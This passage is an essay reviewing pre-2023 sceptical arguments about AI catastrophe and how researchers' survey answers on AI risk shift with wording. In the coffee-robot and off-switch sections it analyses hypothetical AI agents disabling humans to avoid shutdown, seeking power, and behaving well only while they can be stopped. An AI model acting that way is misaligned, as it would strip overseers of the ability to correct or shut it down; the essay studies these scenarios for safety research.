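Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a journalist asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Ng replied that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said evil AI might become a problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to do anything productive about it now.

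The argument for catastrophe requires only a machine that competently pursues a badly chosen goal, whereas Ng talked about machines turning evil or becoming conscious. His main point was about timing, though, and someone could accept the whole argument and still agree with him on that. He had some evidence that human-level AI was far away. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. Ng inferred that people learn in a very different way and that engineers would need new algorithms. That was reasonable, but it did not show whether the new algorithms would take ten years or three hundred.

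That December he spoke at a symposium at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's biggest conference. Krakovna (2015), one of the organisers, reported in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that he had changed his comparison from overpopulation on Mars to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He also said that somebody should be doing long-term safety research, though it was not his cup of tea. His main argument was that even superforecasters cannot predict anything five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Murray Shanahan, another organiser, pointed out that in that case nobody can rule out general AI within twenty years. Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered the complaint that nobody knew how to work on the subject by listing problems researchers could start on, such as keeping a system's goals stable, making it interruptible and containing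 it.

In March 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) covered another of Ng's talks, in which he returned to comparing fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His support for safety research never became as famous as that comparison.

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI" being developed in the next few hundred years. He explained that a program could learn to label pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is, and that a Roomba does not know that people exist. An AI able to harm humanity on purpose would need an understanding of the world, some way of acting on it and a deep knowledge of people. Brooks thought each of these would be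 harder to achieve than landing a winged machine on a branch as birds do, which had taken engineers about a century of powered flight.

Apart from the malevolence, those requirements do bear on the argument, since a machine with a bad goal is only dangerous if it can get its way. Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, written for Yudkowsky's organisation, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The study found no difference between the forecasts of experts and non-experts, and a strong tendency in both to put the event 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks took this to mean that "no one knows, they just guess". His own guess was centuries. So he had read something by the people who worried about AI catastrophe, but it was about dates, and he never mentioned their reasons for worrying.

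Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI and surveyed AI researchers on the subject in 2016, objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". In an essay partly reprinted in The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he wrote that people assume a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will. Omohundro and Bostrom did not assume this, because in their examples the designers supply the goal. A related but better argument is that people could build very capable systems that answer questions without pursuing any goals. Karnofsky made this argument to Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence*.

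*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) was the first report of Stanford University's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*. Its seventeen authors included Brooks and Etzioni, and journalists often cited it as the field's considered opinion. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to soon. This finding covers only imminent threats, and the panel's subject was life in 2030. The panel did not say which of Bostrom's premises it rejected.

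### Davis on Bostrom's book

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the most careful early criticism. His review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, titled *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in March 2015, a few months after he finished it. Davis thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for comments, so someone who took AI risk seriously had seen a draft. He praised the book's opening chapters as the best survey he had seen of the routes to machine intelligence, but criticized the rest.

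Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and Davis thought Bostrom's forecast of a fast rise depended on this simplification. Davis wrote that running a machine ten times faster only saves time, because the slower machine can do the same things if people wait. He also doubted that a big gain in intelligence would bring a big gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison was an elephant and a mouse. Brooks made a related complaint a little later in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), using Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words like "intelligence" that people pack with many meanings.

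Davis also argued that a machine able to manipulate people well must know what they think is right, and he could not see the technical difficulty in getting such a machine to behave accordingly. He suggested naming some admirable dead people, whom the machine could not influence, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. As a last resort, engineers could hide a device inside the machine that would cut its power or set off a small grenade on receiving a signal.

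MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published in February 2015, called Davis's critique of Bostrom one of the more substantive ones but complained that it exaggerated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom never wrote that a superintelligence would be omnipotent or that building one would be easy. A reader's post, *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, found no significant misrepresentation. Davis's phrase "virtual omnipotence" is stronger than anything in Bostrom, but Bostrom does describe a system that could defeat everyone's united efforts to stop it.

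MIRI had the stronger argument on speed. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, and Bostrom feared an opponent with that kind of advantage. MIRI also held that the argument for AI risk did not need a single quantity called intelligence, only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system improve that same ability.

Davis and MIRI disagreed less about ethics than they seemed to. MIRI replied that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, and that telling it to imitate admirable people who have died would work only if it was already disposed to do what people told it. Davis imagined that the machine would learn about people before receiving its instructions, while MIRI thought that by then it would have some goal of its own. Language models have since developed in roughly the order Davis imagined,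 learning a great deal about morality from text before their makers train them to follow instructions, though the makers still have trouble getting them to act reliably on what they have learned.

Davis's argument about the hidden grenade was weaker. Bostrom had already pointed out in his book that a machine has reason to behave well for as long as it knows it can be stopped, and Davis did not discuss this reply. Still, he hardly dismissed the danger. He called general AI "potentially dangerous" and said he would not object to rules that halted AI research far short of human intelligence, which would be stricter than most of what Bostrom proposed.

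### Chollet on the intelligence explosion

François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the widely used neural-network software Keras, published an essay in November 2017 arguing that an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Good had described in 1965, is impossible. Yudkowsky quoted most of the essay and answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a response no other critic in this period got from a leading proponent. He accepted Chollet's summary of the idea as more or less what he had meant in 1998 when he coined the term "seed AI" for a machine that sets off such an explosion.

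Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply used a rule for predicting coin tosses that goes back to Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of another head at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

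After four heads in four tosses, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next toss. The no-free-lunch theorem describes a world where every possible sequence of tosses is equally likely. The rule would be useless there, because even a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. Real coins have biases, and Laplace's rule adjusts to any of them, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. A person is more general still, since a person would also spot a repeating pattern such as head, tail, tail. People can likewise be smarter than octopuses across the problems the world actually contains, however the two compare on average over all imaginable problems. This seems decisive against Chollet's use of the theorem.

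Chollet also argued that if intelligence gave people so much control, the cleverest humans would be running the world. Yudkowsky answered that all humans have nearly the same brain, so comparing them reveals little about what a different design could do, just as studying the cleverest chimpanzee wouldn't show whether humans could reach the moon. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had taught itself Go in three days and surpassed all human knowledge of the game.

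The essay's strongest argument was about bottlenecks. Chollet thought science progressed at a roughly constant pace despite enormous gains in people, money and tools, because each improvement leaves some other part of the system as the limit. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracy. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress fifty times. Neither man had data on what happens when machines do the research, so a reader could reasonably have been unsure who was right.

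Even if Chollet's conclusion were correct, much of the case for worry would remain. If engineers improve AI systems gradually but never learn to give them the right goals, the systems could still become dangerous, though with more warning. When Chollet posted the essay, he got so little serious criticism that he wondered on Twitter whether the "braindead arguments and insults" he received meant he was right.

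### The coffee robot

On 26 September 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They wrote that humans evolved as violent primates who needed intelligence to get on top, and that machines have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. Intelligence by itself, they argued, does not create a drive for domination, "any more than horns do". They added that female elephants are intelligent and cooperative, and that even among humans the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

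LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal, which is also the point of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They did not mention his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a machine would have a reason to survive even if it had no survival instinct. As a safeguard, they offered Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, a fictional rule against harming people, though Asimov's stories are largely about such rules going wrong.

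LeCun then linked to the article on Facebook, and the argument that followed is the best record of how leading researchers answered one another before 2023. It survives because a reader copied it into a post titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter, Elliot Olds, opened by saying that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, and that he had never seen LeCun address this directly.

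Stuart Russell joined in with a toy example, a Markov decision process. This is a standard model in which an agent moves between states, its actions change the chances of what happens next, and some outcomes earn a reward. In Russell's example, the only reward is for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off on the way, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the chance that the human switches the agent off first, leaving the button alone earns 1 − *p* on average and pressing it earns 1. The agent should therefore press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody has given it fear, hatred or ambition.

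Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun to respond to that. LeCun replied that the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and rather incompetent to provide no way to add more safeguards later. He argued that people could still physically attack a machine, however clever it was, just as a virus can kill a person. He also argued that a machine designed only to stop a rogue AI would always beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He wrote that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but that it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where brilliant designers set idiotic goals.

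Zador answered that the robot would be unwise to press the button, since people might retaliate or build protector robots. He added that an omnipotent robot would have harmless options, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

The whole disagreement fits into Russell's arithmetic. Let *q* be the chance that pressing the button provokes a reaction that stops the coffee, and let *K* be a penalty that the designers attach to harming people. Pressing now earns 1 − *q* − *K*, so the agent presses only if

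*p* > *q* + *K*.

Zador was claiming that *q* is large, and LeCun that any sane designer would make *K* large. In Russell's model both are zero. Russell replied, with some sarcasm, that changing the example did not make his calculation wrong. Setting *K* for one button is easy, but the designer has to anticipate every harmful way of getting the coffee. Zador's force field injures nobody and might carry no penalty, yet Russell pointed out that he was trying to avoid outcomes such as a robot nobody can ever switch off.

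LeCun compared worrying that AI would lack safeguards to worrying that cars would lack brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave them out. He added that instrumental aims drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones; otherwise, solitary animals such as orangutans would also seek dominance. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why people would build machines that did not share their values, though she acknowledged that value alignment was still a research problem. Richard Mallah, who worked on AI safety, replied that there are too many exceptions to write them all into a goal, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

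Russell told Rossi that people were giving machines fixed objectives "all the time." Textbooks assumed a fixed, known objective, he said, and engineers had already built social-media systems that maximised clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent on the site as a criterion about two years before. LeCun thought this showed that people correct bad objectives when they notice them, while Russell thought it showed that competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both were right about Facebook, but the case could not settle their disagreement, because no Facebook algorithm had been able to resist the correction.

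LeCun maintained that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such", and Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. Zador conceded that value alignment was important and unsolved, but insisted that killing the human was a freak solution, like solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, and almost never the best one. Two years later, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a relevant theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). It shows that in many simple environments, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, including by avoiding shutdown. The theorem is about ideal agents that always choose the best action, and trained systems may not behave like them.

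Bengio, who has since described how his own view changed, repeatedly summarized both sides. He thought the question depended on whether people could solve value alignment, and suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success but Russell would not. He also worried that a machine smarter than people might thwart their attempts to set its objectives. LeCun proposed building equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to judge another's output. Bengio, who had helped invent these networks, replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a system trained against a fixed one fails by converging on a single kind of output.

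Late in the thread, LeCun listed what he thought everybody accepted: nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable, and people must update them when things go wrong. He thought the remaining risk, accidentally building something powerful whose bad objective nobody could change, was small. No existing AI was autonomous, he said, and until someone had a design for one they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that a bad objective will do more harm when a future system pursues it better, and that people can see this without knowing how the system will do so.

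LeCun did not address Bostrom's 2012 replies that a machine could keep checking whether it had really finished its task, and that it would have reason to stop people from changing its goal. Nobody in the thread announced a change of mind. But LeCun named the argument, stated it in a form Russell could recognise, and answered several of its premises within hours or days of an article in which he had done none of this. He had also heard the argument before. In the thread he quoted a *Vanity Fair* interview in which Russell had complained that people had explained the coffee example to LeCun "in very simple terms". A critic's article can therefore leave out arguments the critic has considered.

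### Mitchell's objection

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, disputed the premise that LeCun and Zador had accepted. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, first published in *The New York Times*, quoted both Russell and Bostrom. She used the more cautious of two wordings of Bostrom's conclusion, that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" rather than the default outcome. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating people. Mitchell doubted that a machine could be so brilliant and yet have no common sense.

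In humans, she argued, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self. The aims of a machine with general intelligence would likewise develop with the rest of its mind as it lived among people, rather than being inserted by somebody, and the common sense and social judgement that general intelligence requires would restrain it. She borrowed an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons calculate rapidly, but nobody can use that speed to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might be similarly unable to use the speed of its own circuits.

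Mitchell admitted that she couldn't prove any of this. A skilled swindler has common sense and social judgement and uses both against other people, so the abilities she listed do not guarantee good aims. MIRI had drawn that distinction between abilities and aims in its reply to Davis, but Mitchell did not discuss it. Her 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, deals mainly with how soon AI will match people. It lists four fallacies that make AI researchers too optimistic, including the belief that intelligence is all in the brain.

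LeCun and Zador thought AI was safe because a system's goals don't depend on its intelligence, while Mitchell thought so for the opposite reason, that they do. At least one of these reasons must be wrong, and there is little sign that the sceptics debated the question with each other. But their disagreement makes it unlikely that they were copying one another.

### How the texts compare

Here the four questions apply to each text as its author left it, with LeCun's Facebook comments listed separately from his article.

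| Critic | In the critic's words | Names the argument | States it acceptably | Answers a premise | Answers earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, in Robohub | "pure fear mongering" | No | No | Partly, on capability | No |
| Etzioni, in The Dragon's Tales | "equates intelligence with autonomy" | No | No | No | No |
| Ng, in Splinter | "just not productive to work on that" | No | No | No, only the timing | No |
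| Stone and colleagues | "no cause for concern" | No | No | No, only the timing | No |
| Davis | "virtual omnipotence" | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Chollet, quoted by MIRI | "Intelligence is not a superpower" | Yes | Yes | Yes, on self-improvement | No |
| LeCun and Zador, in Scientific American | "It wouldn’t." | No | No | No | No |
| LeCun, on Facebook | "moronic objectives with no safeguards" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
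| Mitchell | "I can’t prove it, but I believe" | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |

Three of the eight published texts, those by Davis, Chollet and Mitchell, show engagement with the argument. If LeCun's Facebook comments are counted alongside his published text, the total rises to four. None of the eight texts fully answers the proponents' replies. Other readers would classify a few of the texts differently. Brooks in particular might deserve more credit, since his doubts about capability were specific.

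Mitchell's newspaper essay quotes the people she disagreed with and is about as long as LeCun and Zador's article, so lack of space does not explain the failures.

### Russell's answers to the sceptics

Russell wrote his 2014 essay *Of myths and moonshine* in response to Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier had asked his readers to imagine cheap drones that fly around killing people. He argued that it would make no difference whether teenagers or an AI controlled them, so society should worry about the drones, not the algorithm. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) remarked that some of the scientists who commented on the conversation "probably haven't had time to read Superintelligence yet", since Bostrom's book had come out only months before, and allowed that they might be answering arguments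 they had heard elsewhere. The policy researcher Miles Brundage made a similar complaint in his review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, writing that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas "abound".

Russell replied that the concern was about machines that make very good decisions, not about consciousness. This also answers Lanier's point, because a good enough decision-maker could find its own ways of acting on the world, for example by paying people. To those who thought the danger was centuries away, Russell pointed out that Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction a day after Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The episode shows that a well-informed forecast can fail within a day.

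Russell took up the published objections one by one in *Human Compatible* (2019). If astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, he wrote, nobody would call it too soon to prepare. Instead of Ng's comparison with Mars, he proposed a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe. The Stanford panel had doubted that superhuman robots were possible, and Russell likened this to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. These are good answers to the idea that a distant problem deserves no thought. They are weaker against Ng's complaint that nobody knew what to do yet, and the asteroid comparison is imperfect because astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will arrive.

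Russell had published *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues, a mathematical analysis of whether a robot that is unsure what its owner wants will let itself be switched off. Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of doing harm worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and shutting itself down is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets the owner stop it, the owner will allow only the good case, so the average is 6 and the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch.

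A machine that is unsure what its owner wants can have reason to let the owner switch it off, but it loses this caution if it becomes certain of what the owner wants, or if the owner often makes mistakes. Davis and LeCun were therefore right that designers can build machines that accept being switched off. Russell objected that the standard method, giving the machine a fixed objective, does not produce them. Bengio had told LeCun on Facebook that he liked the approach of keeping the machine uncertain.

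Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted the objections into kinds in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). Some concern priorities, such as Ng's view that other things matter more now. Others are technical, such as Chollet's claim that an intelligence explosion cannot happen. Others, such as LeCun's, hold that safety measures will be enough. Yampolskiy also listed ethical objections and objections he attributed to bias. The scheme helps show that critics who all sound dismissive may be denying quite different things, but it cannot show how many researchers held each view. He also compared the sceptics to people who reject other scientific findings, which assumes that the risk is as well established as those findings.

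### What the missing rebuttals prove

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have drawn a conclusion from how thin this literature is. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page titled "But experts don't all agree about the risks!" has them complaining that some eminent scientists dismiss the concerns "without articulating much in the way of counterargument". One might think that if the critics had a good answer, somebody would have written it up properly.

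Critics had little professional reason to publish rebuttals. Machine-learning conferences accept papers that report new methods and results, which a rebuttal of a philosopher's book would not offer. Davis got his criticism into a journal because journals print book reviews, and Chollet received insults for his. A young researcher who spent three months answering Bostrom would have had no conference paper to show a hiring committee.

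Most of the case for worry had also appeared in blog posts, institute reports, an edited volume on global risks and a philosophy journal, where machine-learning researchers do not look. Scientists usually expect people with a surprising claim to bring it to them. When researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley did so in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the field responded as it normally does, by citing the paper and working on the problems. The paper was about accidents, such as a cleaning robot breaking things, and barely touched on extinction.

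Given these incentives, the lack of a published rebuttal is only weak evidence that no good one exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers who had a good answer would publish it 40% of the time, and that researchers without one would still publish something that looked like a good answer 10% of the time. A reader who initially thought it 50% likely that a good answer existed, and then found none in print, should lower that estimate only to 40%.

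None of this excuses the critics who did publish. Brooks, Ng, Etzioni and LeCun told the public that the worry was mistaken, and they could have explained what it was in a sentence or two. Their texts are better evidence of a default attitude than other people's silence is, except for LeCun's, because the Facebook thread shows that he had more to say.

These eight texts are a poor sample of the field, though. Journalists seek comment from famous people, who answer without preparing. People with strong opinions are more likely to write essays than people who are mildly worried or doubtful. The Mars remark is famous because it is funny. Two of the writers, Brooks and Etzioni, also helped write the Stanford report, so the eight texts contain fewer than eight independent opinions. LeCun, Ng and Etzioni ran AI research for organisations that needed the public to trust AI, while Russell, who argued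 the other side, had a book to sell. Legg and Bengio were just as prominent as the critics and took the danger more seriously. The record leaves out doctoral students and ordinary engineers who never wrote about the subject.

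## Survey wording as a test of whether opinions are formed

A handful of prominent people published arguments against AI risk before 2023, but most machine-learning researchers never wrote about it. Surveys reach some of these researchers, but nearly everyone who is asked a question answers it, including people who had no opinion until then. Opinion researchers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly with American voters. One of their checks is to ask different people the same question in different words. Someone who settled the matter years ago should give much the same answer to either wording.

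### Opinions made up on the spot

Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) he reported that on a typical policy question only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, when ten would have done so by chance. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 ones. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 ones less well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that the rest were answering more or less at random, and he called the random answers non-attitudes. A population in which 30% of people have fixed views and 70%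 toss a coin would produce his thirteen in twenty, because the 30% always give the same answer and half of the coin-tossers do so by luck.

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested the idea more directly in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980) by asking people whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act. The act did not exist, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on the subject.

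These invented opinions partly reflected party loyalty. *The Washington Post* repeated the experiment in 1995, telling some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that the Republicans in Congress did. People tended to side with their own party. They knew nothing about the act, but they knew whom they usually agreed with. A specialist with a default attitude is in much the same position.

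John Zaller and Stanley Feldman gave a kinder explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They thought that most people have considerations on both sides of any issue and answer from the few that a question brings to mind, so the wording and the questions just before it affect the answer. Suppose 80% of a person's thoughts about a policy favour it. If a question brings one of them to mind at random, the person gives the same answer in two interviews 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). This is close to Converse's figure, even though the person isn't answering by coin toss. If nine thoughts come to mind and the person goes with the majority, the two answers agree about 96% of the time.

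On this account, people who have thought little about an issue give unstable answers because few considerations come to mind. People whose thoughts are evenly divided also give unstable answers, even if they have thought about the issue a lot, so a survey may not distinguish a scientist who has studied a question thoroughly and remains torn from one who has not studied it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

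In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey. In May and June 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and the invitation did not mention its subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at the same two conferences. In 2023 it wrote to people who had published in six conferences and journals, and offered each person $50.

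| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The surveys are useful here because the team randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of the same question. Two groups of several hundred people picked at random from the same pool should hold nearly the same opinions, so when their answers differ by a lot, the wording is the most likely reason.

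### Every task and every occupation

Most respondents forecast when machines would reach what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In 2023 the first group's combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 and the second group's by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

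The gap is also in the wrong direction. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

In the 2016 survey, respondents with a first degree from a North American university expected machines to do every task within 74 years, but those asked about the job of AI researcher thought automating it would take about 124 years. For people who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. Both groups put the automation of AI research, the one occupation they all knew well, decades after the point when machines could do every task.

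The answers may differ because people understood the two questions differently, in which case they might have had a formed opinion on each. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the 2023 report, suggested that people might picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or might forecast when employers would actually replace workers, although they were told to think about feasibility. Only the "tasks" group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

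The order of the questions could also have mattered. Before forecasting the end of all human occupations, respondents made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. They had therefore just spent a few minutes thinking about the jobs that are hardest to automate, while the "tasks" group had not. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict that these earlier questions affected the answers. It is difficult to say which date was the field's real opinion, because the later one came from people who had thought a little more, but about questions that the survey designers had chosen.

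### Two ways of asking for a date

The other experiment asked for the same forecast in two ways. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until the event would have each chance of having happened. The other half received three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and estimated the probability that the event would have happened by each one. A researcher who would answer "50% by 2050" to the first question should also answer 50% when asked for the chance by 2050.

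In 2023, survey respondents who were given probabilities and asked for dates put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those given dates and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 combines these two answers, about 2040 and about 2057. Respondents who were given dates also gave later forecasts in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys and in a separate team's 2019 survey.

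Nobody has established the reason. Perhaps a doubter who is given a date can enter a low probability, while a doubter who is given "90%" has to name a year or write "never", and most people prefer to name a year.

The two ways of asking produced forecasts 17 years apart, which is more than the 13 years by which the headline forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. But the move was probably real, because even the group with the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the 37 years that both groups together had given in 2022. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. So the researchers' opinions on timing responded to events, which pure non-attitudes would not do, but their numbers also depended heavily on the form of the question.

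There were also signs of haste. In 2023, about 2,750 people answered questions about dates, and 206 of them gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, as if machines were less likely to be able to fold laundry by 2043 than by 2033. They made this error even though they publish on probabilistic models. The whole questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes.

### Three ways of asking about extinction

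Forecasts of dates are only indirect evidence of whether anybody had thought about AI catastrophe. In 2023 AI Impacts also varied the wording of its question about catastrophe. One group of 1,321 people gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group, of 661, gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. A third, of 655, answered the first question with a limit of 100 years.

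| Wording | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity. People might also use AI to build weapons, for example. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, but the median estimate for it is twice as high. Similarly, in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged that a woman with a history of activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. People tend to rate specific stories as more likely because they are easier to imagine.

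The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference between the groups. People usually answer such questions with round numbers such as 0, 1, 5 or 10, so the median jumps from one of these to another. Just under half of the first group and just over half of the second gave 10% or more, and that difference of four people in a hundred was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The difference between the means is more reliable. It is only 3 percentage points, but that is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 survey, which had 149 and 162 people in the two groups.

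Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than 2 points. Respondents may have ignored the limit, or they may have thought most of the danger lay within the century, which would fit a forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence.

A larger inconsistency appears between these questions and another that all respondents answered. It asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, well below the 14% to 19% that the same people gave when asked about extinction alone. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI catastrophe could happen before machines can do every task. But a more likely explanation for the gap is that seeing the other four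 options reminded people of everything else that could happen.

The answers about extinction, though, were fairly steady compared with the dates. Each of the four questions produced a median of 5% or 10% whenever AI Impacts asked it, in 2022 or 2023. The team also tried two wordings of a question about whether society should give more priority to AI safety research. One listed work on bias among the examples. About 70% wanted more priority either way.

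### How many had thought about it

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked people how much they had previously thought about these subjects. Only 7.6% said "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 10.3% said so about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. (Grace and colleagues don't give a year for these shares, but report them in an appendix on how they recruited and paid people in 2023.) They cite the figures to reassure readers that AI enthusiasts had not dominated the survey. Judging by the same figures, roughly nine out of ten of these experts seem to have been giving a view on something they had not thought about at length.

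That reading depends on whether "a lot" of thought counts as serious thought. In another table in the same paper, 1,113 people said they had given the social impacts of AI "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, and 621 said "very little" or "a little". If nearly all of the 2,778 respondents answered, the 1,113 are about 40% of them, a large minority rather than a small one. People also judge their own thinking generously, and someone could think a lot about the social impacts of AI without ever encountering the argument from instrumental convergence. Those who had thought more gave higher probabilities of a terrible outcome, though that link has more than one explanation.

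Converse's successors learned to ask people whether they had an opinion before asking what it was. AI Impacts let people skip most questions, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. But respondents had to answer the question about the five outcomes to continue, even if they had no opinion. The median of 5%, the most quoted result of the series, comes from that question.

### An awkward result for both sides

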